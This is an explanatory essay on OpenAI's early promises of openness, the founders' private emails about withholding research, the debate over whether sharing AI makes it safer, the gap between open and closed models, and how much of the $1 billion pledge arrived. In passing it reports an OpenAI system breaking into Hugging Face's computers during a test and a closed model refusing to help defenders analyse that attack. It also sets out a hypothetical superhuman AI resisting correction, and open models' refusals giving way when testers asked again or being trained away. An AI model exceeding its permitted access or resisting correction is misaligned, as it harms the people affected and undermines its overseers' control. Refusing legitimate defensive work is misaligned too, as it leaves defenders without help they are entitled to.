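### AI safety organisations

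The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies how to keep very capable AI systems under control. Its launch-day post, by someone who had been talking to Altman and Brockman while they put the team together, said that both had "a keen interest in making sure that AI has a positive impact". In the same post, MIRI welcomed a new research centre on the future of AI at Cambridge, which had a grant of $15 million over ten years. The grant was 1.5% of what OpenAI's backers had pledged, which helps explain why people who worked on AI safety were excited about OpenAI.

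The author also expressed optimism that OpenAI would produce new research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, "in addition to AI capabilities research". In November 2021 the author struck out that sentence and added a correction saying it had left out "a bunch of pessimism". According to the correction, the author had expected OpenAI to work mainly on capabilities, making AI more powerful, and had only hoped for a good amount of safety work too. Although this recollection came six years later, it is a reason not to take the polite welcomes of December 2015 at face value, especially from people who hoped to work with OpenAI.

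The private expectation was accurate, at least at first. In March 2017 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy (2017), explaining a grant to OpenAI, described most of OpenAI's work as "advancing the state of the art in technical AI research". Open Philanthropy thought that OpenAI's leaders shared its concern about the risks of advanced AI, but it had disagreed with how OpenAI described those risks at launch. The founders had emphasised distributing AI widely, which Open Philanthropy thought might reduce the danger or increase it.

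The Future of Life Institute, which had received $10 million from Musk that year, posted the whole statement on launch day without comment. On 17 December, Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, published the fullest criticism from people worried about AI safety. He argued that open-sourcing AI would help the most careless developers, and his readers left almost 800 comments.

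On 2 January 2016, an acquaintance whose name is blacked out in the published copy of the email sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay. The sender had seen Musk, Altman and others "doing a lot of interviews recently extolling the virtues of open sourcing AI" and warned that their approach might be "very dangerous". Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman that morning.

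## Deciding what to share and what to hold back

Demis Hassabis was the acquaintance who warned Musk on 2 January 2016. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the email from the Musk v. Altman court documents with his name on it. Within an hour, Sutskever and Musk had agreed that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to human-level AI. Three weeks earlier, Altman had told Steven Levy that everything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. Whether the founders misled people depends on what they had promised and when they began planning exceptions.

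### The wording of the public promise

The launch statement's promise of openness is two sentences long and contains three commitments. OpenAI later changed another part of the page, but these two sentences are still worded as Fortune (2015) quoted them on launch day.

The first was that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code". This did not oblige researchers to publish, and OpenAI could encourage publication in general while forbidding it in a particular case. The word "or" also meant that someone who described a result in a blog post and kept the code private would still have published something, though a blog post can leave out most of what another laboratory would need to repeat the work. The promise set no deadline either, so OpenAI could have published a method years later without breaking it.

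OpenAI also promised that "our patents (if any) will be shared with the world". This was the firmest of the three promises, since it covered every patent and applied to everyone. But "if any" left OpenAI free not to apply for patents, and a laboratory that keeps a method secret has no patent to share. Brockman and Sutskever also did not explain what sharing meant, which could have been a free licence for everyone or just a promise not to sue.

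Finally, OpenAI would "freely collaborate with others across many institutions". Collaborators often see work that outsiders don't, so a lab can collaborate widely and still keep secrets from the public. In the same sentence, Brockman and Sutskever said they expected to work with companies, which often want confidentiality in return for their help.

OpenAI could have kept a trained model private without breaking these promises, though it could not have stopped publishing altogether. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Of these, the promises clearly covered only science and source code, and they covered both weakly. OpenAI did not promise to disclose how powerful its systems were or how it kept them under control, although this information could matter more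 to the public than the code.

On launch day, The Next Web accurately reported OpenAI's promise to share all its patents and encourage researchers to share their work. People who relied on Altman's interview got a very different impression.

### Plans for secrecy before the launch

Altman expected from the beginning to keep some work private. In his plan of 24 June 2015, he told Musk that they would have "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". He didn't explain why they might hold work back or how they would decide. Musk agreed to the whole plan.

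By October, Altman had a more definite proposal, a Safety Board that would act as the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous, according to Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. The phrase suggests a lock that two people must open together. Altman and Musk would be the first two members, and they might add three more over the following year. Musk replied that governance was critical because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

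The plan of 20 November was a later version of the same idea. Under it, staff would need the board's consent to release dangerous technology. The launch statement mentioned neither plan.

In a 17 December essay on his blog, Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander, an outsider, wrote that he hoped OpenAI's leaders would "have a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly". He had read the Levy interview closely and quoted it at length, but he did not know that Altman had proposed such a process.

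### The exchange with Hassabis

Hassabis wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI was "not some sort of panacea" for the safety problem and might make the world less safe. He linked to Alexander's essay for the more obvious arguments, mentioned "other important considerations" without naming them, and asked for Musk's counterarguments.

Hassabis ran the company that OpenAI's founders most wanted to beat, so his motives for the warning are hard to judge. If OpenAI published everything, DeepMind could use its research for free, which would have been a reason for him to keep quiet. But other competitors could use it too, which might have reduced DeepMind's lead. He had also worried about AI safety for years, and there is no particular reason to think the warning was insincere.

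Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders six minutes after Hassabis sent it. Sutskever replied 48 minutes later with a summary of Alexander's argument. The argument assumed that there would be a hard takeoff, or very sudden jump in ability, and that a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one. In that case, Sutskever wrote, open-sourcing everything would make it easy for an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe one.

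He concluded from the argument that "it will make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI, though he did not say how likely he thought a hard takeoff was. He added that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". In brackets, he wrote that sharing everything was still "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term" for recruitment.

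Musk answered five minutes later: "Yup."

Sutskever went further than Altman had in the autumn. Altman had wanted to check particular releases for danger, whereas Sutskever expected OpenAI to become less open generally, about its science as well as its technology. "Closer" is vague, since any laboratory that makes progress is getting closer to human-level AI, so the email doesn't show whether he expected the change in three years or thirty.

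Sutskever's remark about recruitment is the most awkward part for OpenAI. The founders had publicly presented sharing as a way to benefit humanity, and many of them probably believed that. But here Sutskever gave only a practical reason, which would no longer apply once OpenAI had hired enough good people. Someone who joined because of the openness would have wanted to know that the research director expected it to be temporary.

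### Brockman's answers to Wired

In March 2016, a fact-checker at Wired asked Brockman whether it was accurate to say that OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman sent Musk a draft answer on 21 March to make sure they agreed.

He wrote that OpenAI would always do whatever seemed likely to benefit the world most. For the time being, he said, this meant giving away its research, but in the longer term "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". Musk replied "Sounds good" six hours later.

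Brockman's exception was narrower than Sutskever's. It covered only dangerous technology, and the word "immediately" suggests a delay rather than permanent secrecy. He had also written it for a journalist, so the founders were evidently willing to make it public.

But Brockman added a new promise, much bigger than any in the launch statement. "In all cases," he wrote, OpenAI would be "giving away all the benefits of all of our research", and those benefits should go to the world rather than to any one institution. This promise is hard to interpret. If a company charges for an AI system, its customers benefit, but the company has sold them the benefit instead of giving it away. The promise is also harder for outsiders to check than a promise to publish code, because many of the benefits of research are impossible to measure.

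The fact-checker also asked whether OpenAI believed that giving the most advanced AI to as many people as possible was humanity's best protection against a dangerous private system. Brockman thought this approach was promising, but wrote, "I wouldn't claim we have all the answers." He said OpenAI would look for the answers and act on them, whatever they were. This position was honest, and more cautious than what Altman and Musk had told Levy. It also meant that OpenAI could give up openness altogether and still say it was doing what it had set out to do.

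### The mission page

OpenAI's website eventually included an exception to its promise of open research. Open Philanthropy, which made a grant to OpenAI in 2017, preserved a copy of the page. The page is undated, but on it OpenAI said it had a staff of 60 and linked to Microsoft among its supporters. Altman was still discussing terms with Microsoft in September 2016, so the page is probably from late 2016 or 2017.

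On this page, OpenAI described itself as a laboratory that published at leading conferences, released open-source software tools and explained its research in blog posts. It then wrote:

- "We will not keep information private for private benefit".
- In the long term, it expected to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns".

In the second statement, OpenAI clearly warned the public that it might withhold some of its technology. But it did not say what counted as a safety concern or who would run the processes, and the phrase "in the long term" made the issue seem remote. Altman had already proposed a formal process in October 2015.

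The first statement was in some ways the strongest promise about openness that OpenAI made in these years. At launch, OpenAI had only encouraged its researchers to publish, but now it ruled out secrecy for "private benefit". That phrase most naturally means enriching particular people or companies. OpenAI might argue that keeping a method secret to fund more research benefits its mission rather than any private person, but few readers would have expected that argument.

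### What "open" could mean

Part of the disagreement comes from the name. The founders used "open", or explained it, in at least four ways:

- *Open source*, in which anyone can use and change the code. This is the meaning Musk has given since 2023.
- *Open research*, in which the laboratory publishes its findings. This is closest to the launch statement.
- *Open access*, in which anyone can use the AI, though its maker may keep the code and the trained model.
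- *Shared benefit*, in which everyone gains from AI, whether or not they can use or inspect it. This was Sutskever's explanation in January 2016.

The free version of ChatGPT is open access but not open source, because people can use it without seeing its code. OpenAI (2024) pointed to this free version and its hundreds of millions of users when it defended its record against Musk. Altman similarly said in an interview that March that his job was largely to put the technology in people's hands for free. He also said that he would now choose a different name for the company.

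Musk's explanation of his first choice, "Freemind", is closer to open access than to open source. He wrote in November 2015 that the name conveyed "digital intelligence that will be freely available to all", unlike DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", as Field reports. He may have assumed that free availability would include the code, but he did not write that. In the same exchange, Altman suggested naming the laboratory after the computer scientist Alan Turing. Musk liked the idea as long as the name did not remind people of the Turing test, which sounded too much like replacing humans. A Turing-related name would have implied nothing about openness, so the founders do not seem to have thought then that the name had to convey openness.

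### Whether the founders misled the public

These documents can be read as showing either that the founders led the public to expect more openness than they intended, or that they stated the limits early enough for anyone to see them. It matters when each document became public, because the founders wrote several of the clearest limits in private emails that outsiders could not read for years.

| Date | Document | Readers at the time | Limit on sharing |
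|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June 2015 | Altman's plan | Musk | Some work might not be open source |
| October 2015 | Safety Board proposal | Musk | A "second key" for dangerous releases |
| 20 November 2015 | Plan for the bylaws | Musk and lawyers | Board consent for dangerous releases |
| 8 December 2015 | Certificate of incorporation | Anyone who requested it | Open source "when applicable" |
| 11 December 2015 | Launch statement | Everyone | Publishing "encouraged"; AI spread as widely "as is possible safely" |
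| 11 December 2015 | Levy interview | Everyone | None |
| 2 January 2016 | Sutskever's email | Three co-founders | Less openness as AI gets closer |
| 21 March 2016 | Draft answers to Wired | Musk and an aide | Possible delay for dangerous technology |
| Probably late 2016 or 2017 | Mission page | Everyone | Formal processes for safety concerns |

Altman's interview is the best evidence for the first reading. He had proposed restrictions on releases in October and November, so his plans already differed from his public statement on launch day. Sutskever's email is weaker evidence of what the founders intended in December, because he wrote it afterwards in response to a new argument and may have changed his mind that morning.

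The launch statement supports the second reading more than its critics sometimes admit. Brockman and Sutskever did not promise to release everything, and the word "safely" limited what they did promise. But readers could not tell from the weak wording whether the two were planning exceptions. The first explicit warning on OpenAI's own site was probably the mission page, which came at least nine months after the launch. By then, researchers had chosen jobs and donors had given money.

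OpenAI relied on the second reading against Musk, writing in a March 2024 post that he "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI" and citing his "Yup". The main text of the post quotes Sutskever's email only up to the words about not sharing the science, and omits his next words, about sharing everything for the time being. Musk had complained in his lawsuit that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). His lawyer Steven Molo told the jury two years later that OpenAI's leaders had failed to open-source its technology as its founding charter required, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The 2015 certificate required only that OpenAI "seek to" do so "when applicable".

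OpenAI is at least partly right about Musk. He approved of limits on openness in June 2015, January 2016 and March 2016, so he cannot have believed that OpenAI would publish everything regardless of the danger. But his private agreement is not evidence of what other donors, recruits or the public understood. The January 2016 email became public only when OpenAI released it in 2024.

Musk's agreement also does not cover every kind of secrecy. In these documents, the only reason the founders gave for withholding work was safety, and OpenAI's mission page ruled out secrecy for private benefit. Even someone who had read all their emails up to March 2016 would have expected OpenAI to withhold dangerous systems, not to keep ordinary ones private so that it could sell them.

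Other reasons for secrecy appeared later. In July 2017, according to Field, Musk warned Sutskever and Brockman that China would do whatever it took to get OpenAI's work, and suggested that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed, and proposed adding a for-profit company in 2018 and eventually a government project. In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, told Musk that if OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google but kept doing its research in the open, it might be helping Google "for free", because Google could easily copy any advance and use it on a much larger scale.

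## Testing the claim that sharing AI makes it safer

Karpathy was thinking of OpenAI's interests, but the founders had also told the public that sharing AI would make the world safer. They argued this in a few sentences of the Levy interview, and critics responded at much greater length within a year. Several companies have since released powerful models with open weights, so there is now some evidence to test the claim against.

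### The case for many AIs

Suppose that AI makes whoever holds it far more capable. If one company has it, everyone else depends on that company to behave well, avoid serious mistakes and keep thieves out. If thousands of hospitals, governments, businesses and individuals have equally good AI, a criminal who gets hold of it has no advantage over them. The police can use it to find him, and software companies can use it to repair the flaws he wants to exploit. The company that built the AI cannot dominate the others, because they can manage without that company. And no one has to decide in advance which developer deserves trust.

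This is probably the best version of what Altman and Musk meant. Brockman was more explicit than either of them about what it required. In his draft answers for Wired in March 2016, he wrote that "many agents with about the same capabilities" could restrain a bad one. The argument depends on at least three premises:

- *Similar power.* The defenders' AI is about as good as the attacker's, and they have enough compute to run it.
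- *Defence that roughly matches attack.* AI helps people protect things about as much as it helps others damage them.
- *Gradual progress.* Nobody gets so far ahead in a few weeks that the others have no time to respond.

The premise about defence is plausible for only some dangers. A programmer who finds a software flaw before a criminal does can repair it for everyone. But if every household owned a bomb, the responsible owners could not undo an explosion caused by a careless one.

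### Alexander's objection

In an essay on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander imagined idealists in the 1920s who feared that one country would monopolise nuclear weapons. They invented a bomb that anyone could make from car parts and sent instructions to every household. A small mistake in building it would blow up a hemisphere, and within a week such mistakes had destroyed both hemispheres.

He thought AI might resemble this bomb because a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one. He described a race between "Dr. Good", who tests his AI for as long as necessary, and "Dr. Amoral", who only wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins if they start together. Dr. Good needs a head start, which he might get if the best researchers joined him. But if he publishes his work while he is still testing, Dr. Amoral can download it, skip the tests and switch it on. This can happen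 without malice, because when everything is public, the most careless person with enough hardware decides how fast AI develops.

Alexander next argued that there might be a hard takeoff, in which AI quickly goes far beyond human level. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to early humans with spears, but getting from there to nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands more. He inferred that a small improvement in brains can produce an enormous increase in power. Human brains also had to fit through the birth canal, and computers have no such limit. Once researchers had the basic principles, they might reach human level and then pass it just by simulating more neurons. Giving everyone an AI would then achieve little, because the careful majority would have no time to use theirs to correct careless users' mistakes.

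The comparison with evolution is weak evidence about AI. People took a very long time to get from spears to nuclear weapons, and much of that progress came from accumulating knowledge over many generations. Simulating more neurons also requires more computers. In a reply to Alexander, *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin pointed to the scale of computing that the first human-level AI would need. If only a few large organisations can afford it, Dr. Amoral cannot do much with a free download. Hibbard worried more about those organisations, and wanted the public to oppose secret, large-scale AI projects.

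Alexander's other main objection was that Altman and Musk discussed who would use a superhuman AI as if it were "a microwave or something". He doubted that anyone would know how to control one. His example was Google Maps, which after years of testing still occasionally directed drivers off a cliff, an error Google then quietly corrected. A system more capable than its makers might resist correction, in which case distributing AI widely would not give each person an AI that reliably protected them.

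Openness could help with this problem, since outsiders who can examine a system may find faults that its makers missed. But finding them takes time, and in a hard takeoff Dr. Amoral switches the system on before the outsiders finish. Alexander accepted that OpenAI's approach made the most sense if progress was slow and AI was easy to control.

He did not think a monopoly was dangerous enough to justify the risk. Microsoft had dominated personal computing without taking over the internet, and governments could regulate or break up a company that became too strong. A company could defy the government only in a hard takeoff, where its AI became overwhelmingly powerful before officials could react, and he thought giving everyone the research would be reckless in that case.

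This argument leaves out a company that gains power slowly and legally until the government depends on it. It also leaves out a government that uses AI to escape its citizens' control. Secrecy makes both more likely, because it leaves the technology with whoever already has it. In *Clopen AI*, published by the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna (2016) wrote that many people were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create AGI and choose its values. She noted that people who worked on AI safety disagreed about openness.

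### Counting reckless users

Alexander and Altman agreed that most people are careful, but they drew opposite conclusions from it. Some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that each holder of a powerful AI has a 1% chance of using it recklessly, and that the holders act independently. The chance that at least one of *n* holders is reckless is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

The table gives the results, along with those for holders who are ten times more careful.

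| Number of holders | Chance of at least one reckless user, at 1% each | The same chance, at 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |

If each of 1,000 holders has a 1% chance of being reckless, at least one almost certainly will be. But about 990 would still be careful and only about 10 reckless. Altman was relying on that majority, so his argument depends on whether the careful holders can stop the reckless ones.

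If the careful majority stops 99% of reckless users before any disaster, each holder has a 0.01% chance of causing one, and the chance of at least one disaster among 1,000 holders is 9.5%. With a single holder whom nobody could stop, the chance is only 1%. To match that, the careful majority would have to stop about 99.9% of reckless users.

The founders could fairly object that a monopolist would not be an average person, because enormous power attracts ambitious people and tempts others. If a monopolist had a 10% chance of causing a disaster, stopping 99% of reckless users would be just enough to make sharing safer. Sharing is therefore the better choice only if defence works extremely well or a monopolist would be much more dangerous than other holders. In 2015, nobody had good estimates of how well defence would work or how much more dangerous a monopolist would be.

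### Bostrom's two time scales

Nick Bostrom was more sympathetic to openness than Alexander, at least in the short run. Many people can use the same code at once, so publishing it spreads existing methods cheaply. Bostrom expected the benefit to be small because so much was already public. In the longer run, companies might invest less in research if they could not keep the results to themselves. He thought one laboratory's voluntary openness would still probably speed up progress, and that faster progress would do more good than harm for some time. Self-driving cars, for example, might prevent many of the 1.2 million road deaths a year.

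For the long term, he asked how openness would affect two problems: the technical problem of making a very advanced AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem of making sure that whoever controls it uses it for the common good. Openness helps with part of the political problem by making a monopoly less likely. But it can make the technical problem worse, because a leading developer with rivals close behind cannot pause for safety work without losing its lead. If the last part of that work takes six months, a developer with a one-month lead has to choose between doing it and staying ahead.

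Bostrom also doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check. He pointed out that competition among many humans did little to protect the other human-like species that once shared the planet with them. AIs built from the same public code might all have the same flaw, so the protective AIs could fail along with the dangerous one. He also questioned whether defence would keep up with attack. Someone might learn to make a destructive microbe cheaply while protection against it remained very expensive, and the more groups that could make it, the more likely one of them would release it.

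Even the claim that sharing prevents domination is uncertain. If everyone has the same algorithms, the advantage goes to whoever has the most computers, which favours rich companies and governments. If new ideas matter more than computers, openness can instead help a small group win. Bostrom illustrated this with a model he admitted was too simple to be realistic. Suppose a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding any given idea within a certain time. Ten researchers working together then have a chance of about 65%. If building AGI takes five ideas and everyone keeps their discoveries secret, the team is more than 11,000 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher, because (0.65 ÷ 0.10)⁵ ≈ 11,600. If four of the ideas are public, the team is only about 6.5 times as likely to succeed, so openness helps the lone researcher, who could be either Dr. Good or Dr. Amoral.

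Bostrom did not conclude that laboratories should keep everything secret. He treated different kinds of openness as separate choices:

| What a laboratory shares | Bostrom's view |
|---|---|
| Science and source code | Mostly beneficial early on, but potentially dangerous near AGI |
| Safety methods and analysis of risks | Good, if they do not reveal too much else |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed, because society can prepare but competitors may hurry |
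| Goals, values and governance | Generally good, because they can build trust |

He argues for sharing safety work because developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about performance. A program that plays badly loses games, but an unsafe system may seem fine until it causes an accident. Outsiders are less likely to share the developer's optimism. They do not always need the full code to look for faults, so a laboratory can let them do so without publishing everything.

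This distinction is awkward for OpenAI, because its launch promises were about sharing science and code, which worried Bostrom most in the long term. Bostrom had some connection to the dispute, since he thanked all three DeepMind founders for their comments and none of OpenAI's founders. But he credited openness with several benefits that Alexander had left out.

He also considered a laboratory that publishes freely at first and stops when AGI gets close, roughly what Sutskever had suggested in January 2016. This could bring the early benefits of openness without the later dangers. But a laboratory that can stop sharing whenever it likes has not credibly committed to sharing AGI, so its early openness gives the public little protection against a monopoly.

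### How far open models are behind

People can now partly test these arguments, because anyone can download models nearly as capable as the best closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes a cycle that began in early 2025, in which closed models moved ahead and the Chinese company DeepSeek soon came close again with an open one.

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models depend on what researchers measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares scores on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka counted only publicly available models and noted that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The true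 gap between outsiders and the leading laboratories is therefore probably larger.

The research group Epoch AI found that open models trailed the best closed models in general ability by an average of four months from January to May 2026 (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) estimated the gap for hacking and other cybersecurity skills from GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests may be more reliable because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

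These figures give limited support to the premise of similar power. Open models are close enough behind that a few companies can't keep a given ability to themselves for long. But six months is a long time in a field that moves this fast, and whoever has the best closed model can use it throughout that time.

People also need enough computing capacity to benefit from a model's weights. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it ran out of computing capacity. Anyone who downloads a model that large still has to pay for machines that can run it. Smaller models partly solve this problem. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best systems within a year or less.

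### Attack and defence

The evidence about attack and defence is more worrying, though also incomplete. Britain's AI Security Institute tested several open models on hacking tasks and reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The models' built-in safeguards barely interfered. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but it usually complied when the testers asked again.

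A company can monitor the users of a closed model, ban some of them or withdraw the model, but it cannot recall an open model, and users can train away its refusals. AISI also listed advantages of open models, which people can run privately, adapt and use for safety research that requires the weights. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so its tests measured how well the models attack, not who would win if attackers and defenders both had them.

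One incident in July 2026 supports the founders' side. During a test, an OpenAI system broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the attack with a commercial closed model, but the model refused on safety grounds, so the company ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. Andrew Ng, in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), took this as proof that open models make defence easier. It is only one case. The closed model's developer could have solved the problem by giving trusted defenders fewer restrictions, but defenders who have a model's weights do not need the developer's permission.

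Another experiment found an advantage for attackers. When programmers publish a repair to open-source software, the repair can reveal the flaw before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports using GLM-5.3 to turn such repairs into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Although defenders had already found and fixed these flaws, attackers could have exploited them before the updates reached users.

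Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI replied that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital cannot. Both could be right, because a repair protects everyone who installs it, but many organisations install repairs slowly. To match attackers, defenders therefore need the staff and money to act on what they learn, as well as equally good AI.

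In early October 2026, Nathan Lambert, a prominent supporter of open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had released the weights of Claude Mythos, an unusually capable hacking model, that April. Later that month, researchers disclosed so many serious software flaws that people began calling it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view, noting that finding a flaw is only one step in a successful attack, but admitted that he was nervous about it.

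In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert had earlier called it "a total blessing" that open models reproduce closed ones only after a delay, which he put at 6 to 18 months. AISI similarly treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare. This is a good argument for tolerating open models, but it is not Altman's. It depends on the most powerful systems staying closed at first, so that some defenders have better AI than the attackers.

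### Why Alexander changed his mind

Open-weight models provide less evidence about a hard takeoff. For several years they have trailed closed models by a fairly steady gap, as one would expect if progress were gradual. But in April 2026 AISI observed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. None of these systems is the self-improving superintelligence that Alexander feared, so they cannot show whether one would leave anyone time to respond.

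Alexander was wrong about how AI would spread. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, written in August 2026, he explained that he and other critics of OpenAI's original plan had not known how important compute and large-scale training would become. They had expected that algorithms could leak and that anyone who had them could become a leading laboratory. Someone who downloads a model today can use it but usually cannot afford to build a better one. Hibbard had made a similar point about computing ten years earlier.

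Alexander now describes himself as neutral. He says open weights may let people own their AI instead of renting it on a company's terms, a benefit he had hardly considered in 2015. He still doubts open release can last, because he expects that criminals will do serious damage with open models and that governments will then ban them. He would rather wait for this than campaign for a ban now, since he thinks hackers and amateur bioterrorists would probably cause smaller disasters before they could cause a very large one. He admits that AI might improve too quickly for the smaller disasters to come first.

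Companies have their own reasons to support openness. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft organised a letter in favour of open-weight AI in July 2026, and that 235 companies signed it. The letter warned that closed models could "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", which resembles Bostrom's argument for outside scrutiny. Nvidia, which signed the letter, sells chips to almost everyone who trains or runs a model, and Artzi notes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that it would gain a lot if many companies did so. OpenAI also signed, although it keeps most of its models closed. Earlier that month Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, had written that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape".

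## Turning a billion-dollar pledge into money

Like Alexander, OpenAI's founders underestimated how much AI would depend on computing power, and they needed a great deal of money to correct the mistake. They had announced the laboratory with $1 billion in commitments, but by the end of 2021 the nonprofit had received about $133 million.

### Choosing the number

In October 2015, Altman suggested that Musk start with a $100 million commitment and asked whether he could add $30 million over five years, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Altman hoped to have Bill Gates "locked down next week" but expected nothing from Mark Zuckerberg, who had his own laboratory at Facebook. OpenAI has since said that Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million in total.

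On 22 November, after Brockman sent him a draft of the launch statement, Musk replied that they needed "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment. "This is real," he wrote. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

Musk had a point that $100 million would sound small. Spread over five years, it came to $20 million a year, while Karpathy later estimated DeepMind's 2016 operating expenses at around $250 million, excluding computing. But Musk chose the billion to make an impression, and the founders don't seem to have worked out what the laboratory would cost. His offer to cover the rest is the only known basis for the figure. In court he conceded, "I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars, yes" (The Verge, *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars*, 2026).

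Readers of the launch statement could not have known that so much depended on one man. Brockman and Sutskever did not say how much each of the nine funders had promised or when they would pay. They also wrote that OpenAI would spend only "a tiny fraction" of the money in the next few years, which gave outsiders little reason to ask where it was.

The founders' private plan stayed close to the original $100 million. In February 2016, Altman told Musk that he needed more than he had budgeted because researchers' salaries were high and Musk wanted to grow quickly. In an email listed by Tech Emails, he asked Musk for "$20MM a year" for three years, and Musk agreed. Altman was to give another $10 million a year, and other donors $5 million. The total was $35 million a year, or $105 million over three years, a rate at which raising $1 billion would have taken almost 29 years.

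### Commitments and signed pledges

A commitment can be anything from a signed contract to a friendly assurance. American courts usually don't enforce a promise to make a gift, because the giver gets nothing in return. They are more willing to enforce a promise to a charity, especially if the donor signed a document with an amount and a date, or if the charity spent money because it relied on the promise, though the rules vary by state. Musk's promise would have been a weak basis for a claim, because he made it in an email about the wording of a blog post, before OpenAI existed as a corporation, and gave no schedule.

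No signed pledge for any part of the billion has come to light. The trial exhibits that The Verge lists include grant letters, a lease and tax returns, but no pledge agreement. OpenAI's accounts also suggest there was none. Under American accounting rules, a charity normally records a documented, unconditional promise as income when the donor makes it, and counts the unpaid part as an asset, even if the cash comes years later. It does not record a mere intention to give. OpenAI had total assets of $2.7 million at the end of 2016, according to ProPublica, so its accountants had evidently not treated the billion as money owed to it.

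### What OpenAI received and spent

The table gives the nonprofit's figures from its Form 990 returns, in millions of dollars except where marked.

| Year | Contributions | Total so far | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 11.2 | 2.6 |
| 2017 | 33.2 | 47.0 | 28.7 | 7.1 |
| 2018 | 49.9 | 96.9 | 51.5 | 2.2 |
| 2019 | 33.6 | 130.5 | 3.3 | 30.8 |
| 2020 | 2.7 | 133.2 | 13.0 | 21.3 |
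| 2021 | $3,066 (in full) | 133.2 | 1.4 | 19.9 |

Donors had given $130.5 million by the end of 2019 and $133.2 million by the end of 2021, about 13% of the pledge. OpenAI came much closer to the private plan that Altman had outlined, receiving $96.9 million of the planned $105 million, or 92%, from 2016 to 2018.

It spent $91.5 million in those three years. That is about 9% of $1 billion, which is small if not tiny, so the launch statement was roughly right about spending. If the funders had really put $1 billion at OpenAI's disposal, more than $900 million would have been left. Instead, OpenAI had spent 94% of what it had received. Its net assets, meaning what it owned minus what it owed, would have covered about two weeks at the 2018 rate of spending:

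$2.17 million ÷ $51.5 million × 365 ≈ 15 days

Net assets are not cash, and OpenAI had other money coming. In December 2018, Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years "even with aggressive growth". He was probably counting investments in the for-profit arm that OpenAI was setting up. Reid Hoffman's foundation put $50 million into that arm in 2018, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in OpenAI*. The nonprofit's spending fell in 2019 because the for-profit arm took over most of the staff and costs.

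### The nine funders

In 2023, TechCrunch reporter Kirsten Korosec went through the tax filings to find out who had paid. The table combines her findings with testimony from the trial.

| Funder named at launch | Known contribution |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk | $38 million, by his own testimony |
| Reid Hoffman | About $11 million, through his foundation |
| Sam Altman | $3.8 million, a loan that he forgave |
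| Amazon Web Services | Cloud computing; with Microsoft's, worth at least $800,000 |
| Infosys | A gift of undisclosed size |
| Jessica Livingston | Undisclosed |
| Greg Brockman | None known |
| Peter Thiel | None known |
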